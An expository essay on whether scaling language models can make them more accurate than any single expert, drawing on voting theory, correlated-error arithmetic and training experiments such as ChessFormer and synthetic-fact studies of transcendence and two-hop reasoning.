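# Can scaling up language models make them a more accurate synthesis of current knowledge than any single expert?

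## What the claim says and what would count as meeting it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write text from more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. Specialists wrote some of that text, and people with no particular knowledge of their subject wrote much of the rest. Since the early 2020s, researchers and commentators have argued about what a model can learn from this mixture. The boldest claim is that making models larger is enough for them to combine what all those people knew and state current knowledge on a question more accurately than any single expert could.

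The last condition is easy to overlook because companies change their models in many ways besides enlarging them. If a system outscores an expert after reading forty papers on the question, the result is evidence that reading the papers helped, but perhaps very little evidence about the effect of size.

### How a language model comes by its answers

In the first stage of training, a language model goes through a text word by word and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that the word that did come next would get a higher probability in a similar spot. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares this exercise to autocomplete. Everything the model has learned is stored in the parameters, not in a library or index. Its stored knowledge, meaning whatever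 it can state without looking anything up, therefore carries no record of where it came from.

Scaling means training a model with more parameters, text and computation. According to Bowman, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times the computation of the original GPT, with hardly any change in design. Developers can also use a series of small models to forecast how far the prediction error of a much bigger one will fall. But this is error in guessing the next word of human writing, which differs from error about the world wherever people often write things that are false.

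When a model writes, it uses its probabilities to choose each word. The temperature setting controls how strongly it favours the most probable word. At zero it always chooses that word, and at higher settings it chooses less likely words more often.

After this first stage, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In one method, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds of output they liked more probable. Another method uses answers that a machine can check. A commenter on *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested having the model multiply random four-digit numbers and write out its steps, running code to check the steps, and training on the attempts that pass. The model only has to be right some of the time for the process to start. Such checks add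 information that the original writers never supplied, so what a model gains from them does not come from pooling what people wrote. They also seem to account for a growing share of progress. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an assessment by an international group of scientists, describes improvements as coming increasingly from training after the initial stage.

Developers can also use retrieval, which gives the model documents to read when it answers and leaves its parameters unchanged. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives many statements 80% confidence, about 80% of them are true.

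### Why an imitator might overtake its sources

Bowman, who held posts at New York University and at the AI company Anthropic, gave two reasons to think that a model trained to imitate people could outperform them. First, models train on far more text than any human sees, which gives them more to memorise and "potentially synthesize". Second, reinforcement learning, the later training just described, can reward a good answer that no human has demonstrated. Only the first reason supports expecting much from scaling itself, and in 2023 such synthesis was still only a possibility, as Bowman's "potentially" suggests.

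In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (2023) explained how a model can take in so much. Thousands of identical copies can each read different data and then average the changes to their parameters, so that every copy has what all of them learned. People can't share knowledge this way. In remarks reported by New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2024), Hinton imagined 10,000 people who learn 10,000 different things and then have to teach one another slowly. Sharing parameter changes lets a model learn from more data but doesn't by itself make it more accurate, because the copies share falsehoods as efficiently as facts.

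*Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* relies mainly on the wisdom of crowds, the usual argument for accuracy. At a fair in 1906, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, close to the actual 1,198, because people erred in both directions and pooling their guesses cancelled most of the error. The post argues that a language model does something similar with text. It treats the difference between the word an author chose and the likeliest word, given the preceding text, as noise, and expects a well-trained model to write with less of it than its sources did. One reader objected that this difference is sometimes creativity. Another granted that the argument makes superhuman reasoning possible but saw no reason why most of the error could not be bias, and averaging does not remove errors that everyone shares.

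Another argument common in these discussions is that a language model combines what different writers know instead of averaging it. Much of what the text on the internet records did not originate with any one person, such as the moves of games that chess engines played against each other. A program that predicted those moves well would have to play chess at the engines' level, which no author of the text could do. Similarly, a cardiologist and a soil chemist each write down things the other has never heard of, and a program that predicts what both write has to store both sets of facts. So the limit on what a program can learn is what the whole record reveals, rather than what its most capable contributor knows.

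These two arguments support different conclusions. Averaging helps where many people have answered the same question, and it could in principle make a model more accurate than a specialist in the specialist's own field. It offers little in the long tail, the many facts that rarely appear in written text, because there are too few answers to average. Adding up helps where different people have answered different questions, and it could give a model far more breadth than any one person while leaving it less accurate than each specialist in that specialist's field.

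Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, went further than either. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that one could ask a good enough model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists, and that the model could probably extrapolate the answer from data on ordinary people. He argued that predicting words well enough requires understanding the reality that produced them. He also said the technology might disappoint if it proved unreliable, because users would still have to check everything. By November 2025 he was telling Patel that models generalised inadequately and did better on tests than in practice. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he dated the age of scaling to 2020–2025 and expected another age of research to follow. The return to research is a forecast, and such dates are weak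 evidence, but his view shows one of the best-known believers in next-word prediction looking beyond scale.

The most confident recent version of the claim is based on breadth of knowledge. In early 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that AI already does mental work no human can do, because a person can be an expert in one or two complex subjects and an AI in all of them at once. He ties this to the "burden of knowledge", the idea that as results accumulate, each new scientist needs longer to catch up. Someone who can barely keep up with solid-state physics has no time for the plasma physics literature. One of his readers, a theoretical physicist, described asking a chatbot whether a concept existed in other disciplines and learning that several fields had each invented it under a different name.

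In July 2026, Smith wrote on Noahpinion that the advantage comes from handling vast amounts of data, whether or not the machine is much smarter than one individual. He does not claim superhuman judgement, and thinks it possible that models will never be much better than the most thoughtful people at intuition and taste. His examples mix knowledge stored in the model with material it reads for the task. An AI that goes through a whole literature in a few minutes is using retrieval, and a smaller model with the same documents might do nearly as well.

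### The case for expecting less from size

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* divided the enthusiasts' argument into four steps and accepted three. He agreed that more computation and text will keep lowering prediction error, and that this might continue until only the true randomness of language remains. He also agreed that a model that reached that point would have a large share of all human abilities, because predicting an advanced mathematics textbook, for example, requires knowing the mathematics. He rejected the fourth step, the assumption that ability arrives fast enough along the way to matter. A noticeable improvement might take one tenfold increase in scale or a hundred successive ones. The abilities people care about may also depend on removing the last bit of error, which is too small to measure.

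He expected larger models mainly to "de-noise" what small ones could already do, making their strengths steadier and easier to bring out without adding new ones. He distrusted the evidence of improvement too, because a bigger model is better both at the task and at guessing what the tester wants, and test scores combine the two. He also noted that next-word training rewards a model for reproducing the mistakes a writer would have made, so a model may give a wrong answer even when it is able to give the right one.

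De-noising may help more than he allowed, at least for a synthesis. A user called janus, replying to the post, calculated the chance of finishing a 100-step task in which any error is fatal. At 90% accuracy per step, the chance is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. At 99% it is 37%, and at 99.9% about 90%. This calculation assumes that steps fail independently, which they often don't. Still, a review article contains a hundred or more factual statements, and a model could go from useless to usable just by becoming more consistent on each one, without learning anything new.

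The texts from before 2025 are dated because they describe GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. In a November 2021 preface, nostalgebraist wrote that he no longer fully endorsed his post. His forecast that larger models would achieve little through abstract reasoning was wrong. By July 2026, as Noahpinion recounts, an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. It is harder to say whether nostalgebraist was wrong about scaling, because developers had also added the later training that his forecast left out.

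In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) give a recent version of a rival view. They describe models as lossy summaries of what people have written, like a compressed photograph, and compare them to market prices and government statistics. A price reflects more information than any one trader has, and it can guide a buyer better than the traders' opinions would. But it can also leave out something large, such as the harm from carbon emissions, with no sign that it is missing. On this account, a model could well beat an individual on the subjects its sources discuss most and do badly on others.

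### Four requirements

An accurate synthesis, like a good review article, states what is known on a question, covers the evidence, weighs the conflicts in it and indicates how certain the result is. Eric Drexler's *Large Knowledge Models* (AI Prospects, 2025) describes an ideal system that would make the state of "knowledge, ignorance, and controversy" visible and let readers trace each inference to its sources. Four requirements follow, and a model can meet some while failing others.

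The first is coverage, because an answer that omits the one large trial on a treatment is a poor synthesis even if every sentence in it is correct. The lossy-summary view predicts trouble with rare cases. Farrell and Shalizi point out in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that training for good average performance reduces accuracy in rare cases to improve it in common ones, and that a model may give no signal when it is dealing with a rare case.

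The statements must also be true, so hallucinations count against the claim. Farrell and colleagues called hallucinations "endemic" on the grounds that models have no conception of truth and falsity. That argument is about how the systems work and gives little indication of how often they hallucinate. In February 2026, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* listed hallucinations among the failures that had become less common.

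The model must also weigh conflicting evidence soundly and indicate how certain the conclusion is. This requirement is the hardest to test and the furthest from next-word prediction. If ten weak studies point one way and a single strong one points the other, the most likely sentence, given the literature, may state the wrong conclusion. Drexler proposes that systems consider provenance and consilience (agreement between independent and unrelated lines of evidence) as well as consensus. Calibration is only part of this requirement, because a model can accurately estimate how often it errs and still misrepresent how divided a field is.

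Finally, the synthesis has to be up to date. Farrell and Shalizi note that the largest models cost so much to train that their makers update them only at long intervals, and training on more old text doesn't make up for this. As one participant in the LessWrong discussion observed, earlier papers don't determine the properties of a bacterium that nobody had yet described. Retrieving recent sources is the obvious remedy, so size alone helps least with this requirement.

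### Which expert, and on what ground

An own-field comparison tests a model against experts on questions within their speciality. For example, in BrainBench, the test in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), neuroscientists and language models both try to predict the results of neuroscience studies. Even there, "own field" is a matter of degree, because someone who studies sleep is not a specialist in spinal injury. The researchers asked participants for their subfields and years of experience. "More accurate than any single expert" also means more accurate than the best one, and a model can comfortably beat the experts' average while several of them still score higher.

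An across-field comparison tests a model against one person on questions from many specialities. For example, a model and a lawyer might both sit graduate and professional exams in law, medicine, chemistry and a dozen other subjects. Almost any model trained on text from all these fields would get a higher total score than the lawyer. This breadth is a real advantage, and it may be what matters most to someone whose question crosses disciplines. But a model can get a high total without reaching specialist level in any subject, and even passing a qualifying exam is some way short of that level.

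Exam scores, such as those used to certify doctors, are also weaker evidence of what a model knows than of what a person knows. Examiners test people on a sample of questions because someone who can answer those can usually answer similar ones. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that model abilities may have a different "shape" from human ones, so a model can be inconsistent across questions on which a person with the same overall score would be consistent.

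Both comparisons use individuals, but scientists settle what is known through expert panels and systematic reviews. In a systematic review, a team fixes its question and its rules for including studies in advance, searches for every study that qualifies, and grades the evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) shows how large these collective efforts can be. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

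Such a group is harder to beat than a lone expert because it already has the advantage that the claim attributes to models. Its members fill gaps in one another's knowledge, and their individual errors may cancel out or be caught in discussion. They can also discard a bad study, which an average cannot do. In a related prediction quoted by Noahpinion, the AI researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting political events, because much of the remaining error is inherent in the events and no forecaster can remove it. A panel and a model may face the same limit when the evidence on a question is thin. The panel's disadvantage is that new studies keep appearing while its members write.

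## When a model that imitates many people can outperform each of them

Training rewards a language model for matching the people it imitates, including their mistakes, but several researchers have worked out mathematically when it could still outperform them. Most of their results concern an ideal imitator with unlimited size and training text. Scaling should bring real models closer to this ideal, so the results indicate how much scaling could achieve, at best, through imitation alone.

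### Why exact imitation is not enough

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, start from k experts who answer questions. For a question x, expert i gives each possible answer y with some probability fᵢ(y|x). An expert who never wavers puts all the probability on one answer. Each training example comes from an expert picked at random, with equal chances for all, so the training data as a whole follow the average of the experts' probabilities:

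f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)]

A model minimises its prediction error by reproducing f̄ exactly. To compare the model with the experts, Zhang and colleagues score every answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and write R(f) for the average score of f on a test. Transcendence means that

R(model) > max[R(f₁), …, R(fₖ)]

A model transcends its sources when it scores higher on a test than the best expert it imitates. Because this depends on the test, a model can transcend its sources on a mixture of law and chemistry questions but not on the chemistry questions alone.

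At temperature 1, the ideal imitator gives each answer with the probability f̄ assigns it, which is equivalent to picking an expert at random for each question and giving that expert's answer. Its expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores. Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1 rules out transcendence in this case because an average can't exceed the best expert's score. If three experts score 50%, 60% and 70%, the model's expected score is 60%.

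The wisdom of crowds depends on combining many guesses, a step that is easy to overlook. When fairgoers guessed the weight of an ox, the pooled guess was accurate because Galton calculated the median. A model that perfectly imitated the fairgoers, sampled at temperature 1, would produce one more guess, with a fairgoer's typical error. A larger model or more guesses to train on would make the imitation more faithful but would not bring its guess closer to the ox's weight.

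### How a low temperature turns imitation into a vote

Proposition 2 is that the model outscores every expert at temperature zero if and only if it also does so at every temperature below some threshold. This is because lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely answer until that answer has all of it. Since f̄ is an average over the experts, its most likely answer is the one they collectively gave most often. Choosing it amounts to holding a vote in which the most popular answer wins, even without a majority.

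Suppose 100 writers have answered the same question and 40 of them are right. If the other 60 are split evenly among ten wrong answers, each wrong answer has six supporters, and the right answer is by far the most common. But if all 60 share one misconception, that misconception is the most common answer, even though the writers are just as accurate as before.

Intermediate temperatures have intermediate effects. In practice, setting the temperature to τ means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. For the 100 writers, the chance that the model gives the right answer is then:

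| Temperature | 60 errors scattered over ten answers | 60 errors on one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 16% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

If every writer is right on 40% of a long list of questions, and their errors always scatter like this, the model gets every question right at temperature zero. But the vote leaves out information that a synthesis should include, because a reader gets the same unqualified answer whether 40 writers supported it or 95 did. That difference remains only in the model's probabilities.

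The mechanism works even when a model imitates only one expert. Zhang and colleagues consider an expert who usually gives the best answer but sometimes answers at random. A model trained on this expert alone would give the best answer every time at a low enough temperature. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, also lists this consistency as one way an imitator can outperform people, whose answers vary from one occasion to the next. But experts who check their work remove some of the same errors, so part of a model's lead in a real comparison may depend on how carefully the experts worked.

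Lowering a language model's temperature may not select the most common answer when answers are longer than one word, because temperature applies to one word (or part of a word) at a time. Suppose that 100 writers explain an outbreak of food poisoning. Forty write "infected staff", and the other sixty write "contaminated" followed by one of six foods, with ten writers naming each food. "Infected staff" is the most common explanation, but a model imitating these writers at temperature zero starts with "contaminated", the most common first word, and then names one of the foods. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) includes a proof that sharpening each word differs from sharpening whole answers. In a small example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), a temperature of 0.5 applied word by word left 31% of the probability on answers with an uncertain beginning, compared with 21% when the same sharpening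 was applied to complete answers.

Developers can get closer to a proper vote by having a model answer the same question many times and choosing the most common final answer. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that as the number of samples grows, the winner converges on the model's most probable final answer, which in the outbreak example would be infected staff. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, more samples make the error more certain. This extra computation happens when the model answers, so any gain from it is separate from the gain from making the model larger. Voting is also hard to apply to a whole review article because no two drafts will match, so it can only settle one statement at a time.

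### Condorcet's jury theorem and the commonest answer

The mathematics of such votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) describes the theorem for a choice between two options. If each juror has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and jurors are right or wrong independently of one another, then the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the jury and approaches certainty.

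Most questions have more than two possible answers. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends the theorem to these questions and shows that it can hold even when jurors are right much less than half the time, as long as each is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. This is why the 40 correct writers prevailed when the errors were scattered.

List and Goodin also calculated how many voters this takes. If each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the right answer and 30%, 20% and 10% chances of choosing three wrong ones, the right answer wins outright 51% of the time with 11 voters, 87% with 101 and 98% with 301. If the chances are 34% for the right answer and 33% for each of two wrong ones, the right answer wins outright only 49% of the time, even with 1,001 voters. A rarely discussed fact may get only a dozen votes in the training data, and a larger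 model can record those votes more accurately but can't add to them.

Both premises are doubtful for written text. People who have never met can still make the same mistake because they read the same sources, learned the same methods or relied on the same faulty measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the obvious fix, which is to require only that people's judgments be independent after accounting for these common causes. But the premise about competence then fails when the common causes include misleading evidence, because most people who rely on it are more likely to be wrong than right.

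A more realistic version of the theorem allows for this by assuming only that circumstances favour the truth more often than they mislead. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off below 100%. The ceiling is the share of questions on which the evidence points the right way, plus half the share on which it points neither way. If the shared evidence is misleading on 10% of questions and helpful on the rest, a vote among unlimited writers is right 90% of the time. Misleading evidence will often mislead a specialist too. She beats the crowd only if she knows something that most writers don't, for example that two laboratories failed to repeat a well-known experiment.

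More training text can even make a model less accurate. Adding jurors who are less competent than the existing ones helps a jury outvote individual mistakes but lowers its average competence, so its verdicts can get better or worse. Developers face a similar trade-off when they have used the best text on a subject and can only enlarge the training set with weaker text.

A trained network may not weight answers purely by how often they appear in its training data, however. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, so exact imitation would have split the probability evenly. With 86 million parameters, the correct solutions got 59% when the errors were random, but they had no advantage when a single false rule produced all the errors.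 Correct answers may therefore get slightly more probability than their share of the data, though apparently not against consistent mistakes, which do the most harm to a majority vote.

### How much a large crowd is worth

For numerical estimates, a standard formula gives the cost of correlated errors. Suppose that n sources are equally accurate and don't lean consistently high or low. Each has errors with variance s², which is the average squared error, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two sources. When r is 0, one source's error reveals nothing about another's, and when r is 1, they all make the same error. The variance of the sum of the n errors consists of n terms of s², one for each source, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

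s² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r]

With independent sources this is s²/n, so enough of them reduce the error to almost nothing. If the sources are correlated, the terms with 1/n shrink as the crowd grows, but rs² remains. Since m independent sources would give s²/m, an unlimited crowd with correlation r is only as accurate as 1/r independent sources, or about 3.3 when r = 0.3.

The first ten sources also provide most of the benefit of a crowd. At the same correlation, ten sources are worth 2.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 3.26, so all the sources after the hundredth together add less than a tenth of an independent source. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for decision-makers who combine several estimates, and called the upper limits "remarkably low". INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine,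 gives the example of ten similar experts, who may provide no more information than two or three independent ones.

A specialist whose typical error is half that of the other writers has a quarter of their error variance, so she is as accurate as the average of four independent writers. At r = 0.3, no crowd, however large, can match her, but at r = 0.2, the average of a large enough crowd is almost as accurate as that of five independent writers and beats her. Once there are a few dozen sources, the similarity of their errors matters far more than their number.

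A specialist would find a crowd of her peers much harder to beat. If ten specialists are each as accurate as she is and their errors also have a correlation of 0.3, their average has a typical error about 61% as large as hers. So a model has a realistic chance of beating a specialist if it can pool the judgements of people who know her subject as well as she does, and give little weight to everyone else's.

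### Matching each question to the people who know the answer

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform each of the people it imitates. In *skill denoising*, people's scattered errors cancel out. In *skill selection*, the model gives more weight to the people who are competent on each question and answers as they would. In *skill generalisation*, the model combines what several people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. The paper's example is a cryptographer and a lawyer who work out together whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal.

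Selection works because people choose what to write about. Lawyers write most of the text about law, so a model that predicts what comes after a legal question is mostly predicting lawyers. Proposition 1 doesn't apply here because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered each question. Zhang and colleagues noted that their result might change without that assumption.

For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues derived a condition for transcendence at temperature 1. Let rₐ and r_b be their expected scores on a question, and gₐ and g_b the shares of the text on that question that each of them wrote. Theorem 2.1 is that transcendence requires

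average of (rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) > 0

where the average runs over the questions in the test. Broadly, the expert who is better on a question must also tend to be the one who writes more about it. To derive this, note that the model's lead over expert a is the average of g_b × (r_b − rₐ), and its lead over expert b is the average of gₐ × (rₐ − r_b). Transcendence requires both leads to be positive, and adding them gives the expression in the theorem.

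The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the model's margins over the two experts can have a positive sum even when one margin is negative. Suppose that expert a is right on 90% of all questions, expert b is right on 30%, and a writes 80% of the text on every topic while b writes the rest. The expression comes to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which satisfies the condition. But the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, below expert a's 90%.

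A model that imitates two specialists can outperform both on a test that covers both their fields, even without a low temperature. Suppose a lawyer and a chemist are each right on 90% of questions in their own field and 30% in the other's, and each writes 80% of the text in their own field. The same calculation gives the model 78% in both fields. On a test with equal numbers of law and chemistry questions, each expert averages 60%, so the model beats both by 18 points. On chemistry alone, it scores 12 points below the chemist.

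Whether a low temperature closes that gap depends on why the chemist is wrong about 10% of chemistry. If she has fixed false beliefs, her wrong answers make up 80% of the text on those questions, and the model reproduces them. At temperature zero it is right exactly when she is, and scores 90%. If her errors are slips that vary each time, the right answer is the most common one on every question, and the model scores 100%, though its gain over her 90% comes from denoising.

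Selection alone can't make a model better than the chemist at chemistry. On any one question, the model's expected score is a weighted average of the experts' scores, so it can at best equal the strongest expert's score. Selection is therefore a good explanation of how a model could win an across-field comparison, but a poor one for an own-field comparison. Noah Smith's argument from breadth relies mainly on selection. To beat a specialist on her own subject, a model needs denoising among people at her level, or generalisation.

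### Whether the people who write most know most

In the example of the lawyer and the chemist, the model's score depends on how much each of them writes about their own field. If that share is w, the model scores 30% + 60% × w at temperature 1. It ties with the experts at 60% when w = 0.5 and falls to 48% when w = 0.3. A low temperature might still let the model outperform them, but only if the amateurs make different errors from one another. Abreu and colleagues doubt this because people outside a field often share misconceptions about it.

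What matters here is each group's share of the text, not its share of people, so one textbook author can outweigh many people who each mention the subject once. Developers can also change these shares. If they gave the specialists' text enough weight to raise w from 0.8 to 0.9, the model's score would rise from 78% to 84% with no added parameters.

Cunningham argues that language models work as well as they do because people tend to write about what they know. He says a model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist, but also answers questions about astrology like an astrologer. When he asked GPT-4 in October 2023 about the traits of Virgos, it listed them as if they were facts. He expects the same problem with conspiracy theories and partisan politics, where the most talkative people may be the least accurate.

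These examples are extreme, and the risk is lower for much of what a reader would want from a scientific synthesis, because few amateurs write about topics like the properties of an obscure alloy. Health, diet and economics seem harder, since almost everyone has opinions on them. The phrasing of a question probably matters too. Technical language resembles text by specialists, so it should make the model imitate more of them than everyday words would.

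### Answers that none of the sources had

Cunningham distinguishes four grades of "superhuman" performance. A model reaches the weak grade if its error is no larger than the average person's, and the medium grade if it does at least as well as the average of everyone's answers. To reach the strong grade, it has to match or beat the best individual, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' definition of transcendence. The super-strong grade compares the model with the best answer that anyone gave to each question. A vote can reach the strong grade, but it can't beat the best answer given, because it only picks from people's answers. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that their work on denoising is no evidence that models can find solutions beyond human experts.

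Combining facts can go further. Cunningham's algebraic example can be restated with a field that yields 10 tonnes with fertiliser and irrigation. One farmer has seen it yield 7 tonnes without the fertiliser, and another 6 without the irrigation. Someone who reads both reports can work out that the fertiliser adds 3 tonnes and the irrigation 4, and predict a yield of 3 tonnes with neither, which neither farmer could have done alone. This works only if the two effects simply add up. If they don't, the prediction is wrong, and the reader could not tell from the reports.

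Abreu and colleagues analysed a simpler kind of combination, in which one source states who wrote a film and another states which award that screenwriter won. A model could memorise every such chain separately, or it could store the single facts and learn to join them. If the training text contains 1,000 single facts and 5,000 chains built from them, storing the facts and a general method for joining them takes less room than storing every chain. If training favours the more compact solution, as Abreu and colleagues assume, the model will also join facts that no writer ever put together.

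The argument requires the chains in the training text to outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the method's overhead. Those chains have to come from people who knew both halves, so a model can learn to combine facts across specialities only if its sources provide enough chains within them. Making the model larger doesn't add any. Abreu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models failed some chained questions even though they could answer each part, and this gap didn't shrink as the models grew. They also point out that if a model writes down the intermediate step, here the screenwriter's name, the problem becomes one of selection again, because some source knew the answer to each half. The improvement then comes from the longer reasoning.

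In 2023 Cunningham could not name a clear-cut question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could. A language model has since answered one by disproving the Jacobian conjecture, but by then developers had added a great deal of training beyond imitation. Cunningham had expected training on people's ratings to improve models, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. He cites an experiment in which people preferred summaries by a model trained this way to human-written ones about 70% of the time, though he was unsure whether the human writers had been trying to produce what the raters rewarded.

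## Training experiments that test the theory

It is hard to tell whether a commercial model is more accurate than every writer on the internet, because nobody knows how accurate each writer is. Researchers have avoided this problem by training small models on text by writers whose skill they could measure or set.

### Chess games by weak players

Chess ratings measure skill well, so Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on about a billion games from the free chess site Lichess. They trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, to continue the written record of a game. The first, ChessFormer 1000, was trained only on games by players rated 1000 or below, and the limits for the other two were 1300 and 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. Each model then played 300 games against the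 chess program Stockfish and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500. ChessFormer 1000 reached about 1450, and a player with a 450-point lead would expect to win about 93% of the points in a match. Both models surpassed their sources only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass its sources.

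Most of the improvement came from a few decisive positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning to compare the moves ChessFormer 1000 made at the low temperature with moves it might have made at temperature 1. The low temperature raised its chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. It still missed Stockfish's first choice on about 70% of moves. The model improved mainly by avoiding blunders that most players of its level would also have avoided.

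Zhang and colleagues suspected that ChessFormer 1500 failed because the players it learned from were too alike. In a sample of a million games, they looked at positions that came up more than 100 times and found that players' choices varied less as the rating cap rose. On their account, a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble one rated 2000 in the same way. This would make it harder for a language model to beat specialists in their own field, because specialists are more like the stronger players, with fewer slips and more shared limits. But the evidence is thin, because it rests on three models and few positions from the middle of a game recur often enough to count.

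It is also unclear how much of the gain came from pooling many players. A model trained on a single erratic player would improve at a low temperature too, and the comparison between rating caps can't separate that effect from the effect of pooling. The chess models were all the same size, so ChessFormer is evidence that the mechanism works, but not that scaling strengthens it.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, interpreted the result as support for his view that models organise human knowledge and are not themselves minds. He acknowledged that the paper fit his existing beliefs almost perfectly. He argued that ChessFormer extracts what a group of players collectively knows through roughly a majority vote. This fits Zhang and colleagues' caution that they had shown the removal of errors, not novel reasoning. Farrell also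 took the result as a sign that such models are not on the way to general intelligence. That is harder to justify, because an experiment on denoising can't rule out other ways of surpassing people, and AI systems with more training than ChessFormer have since found mathematical proofs that nobody had written down.

### A world of invented facts

We can learn little about factual knowledge from chess, so Abreu and colleagues built an artificial world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by some 54,500 facts. They copied its structure from a database derived from Wikidata and replaced the real names with invented ones, so no model could have learned the facts beforehand. They then simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about others. These experts wrote short paragraphs in stock sentences, which the researchers used to train models. A model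 scored a point for completing a sentence such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is" with the correct name.

In the denoising experiment, every expert knew the same share of the facts and made random errors on the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to that of a single expert.

The result confirms the arithmetic of voting, but the experiment's design guaranteed favourable conditions. Each false belief replaced one name with a random name of the same type, so a false belief about a country could name any other country. Real people tend to make the same mistakes as each other, such as naming a country's largest city as its capital.

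In the selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics, made each expert a specialist in some of them, and varied how closely the experts kept to their specialities. Accuracy rose as the experts kept to them more closely, and with enough experts it was almost perfect, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

At the loosest setting, an expert who knew nothing about a topic still wrote down 20% of the facts about it that came up. If one expert in a hundred had mastered a topic and the other 99 knew nothing, the hundred would together produce about 20 wrong statements for every right one. A model could still find the right answer if the wrong ones disagreed with each other. Here too, the simulated experts' errors were random substitutions, so denoising may explain some of the accuracy. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about subjects on which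 amateurs share a misconception, where selection matters most.

### Questions that no single expert could answer

The third experiment comes closest to synthesis, because the answers required facts from two experts, as with the screenwriter's award. Each expert knew a single topic and never made an error. Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They added 80,000 sentences that each joined two facts from the same expert, to show the model what a two-step question looks like. They then asked it two-step questions that combined facts from different experts.

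The model had learned almost all of the individual facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type gets 20%. If the model guessed this well whenever it failed to combine the facts, it combined them on only about one question in six.

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of joined examples, as Abreu and colleagues expected from the theory. But the model still failed most of the time, even with 80,000 joined examples and only about 54,500 single facts. Either learning to join facts has a large fixed overhead, or training favours compact solutions less strongly than the theory assumes.

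Adding varied phrasings of the single facts raised the score to 37%, but varying the joined sentences made no difference. Letting the model write down the intermediate name before answering raised the score to over 60%. This gain came from longer reasoning, with the same parameters and facts. In preliminary runs, larger models brought only limited improvement.

### Why two known facts fail to combine

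Results were even weaker in a study where the two facts came from separate documents. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, invented facts about who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. The models could recall each fact and did well on questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The researchers tried controlling where in the network the facts were stored and rewarding the model for identifying the spouse internally, but neither helped.

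The models did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document. They also had some success when only one fact was invented. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, a model could sometimes say who created that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly, compared with about 65% when asked directly for the second fact, such as who created Scala. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns the first fact as something to output and the second as something to look up from a name in the text, so it can't reliably connect the two without writing the name down.

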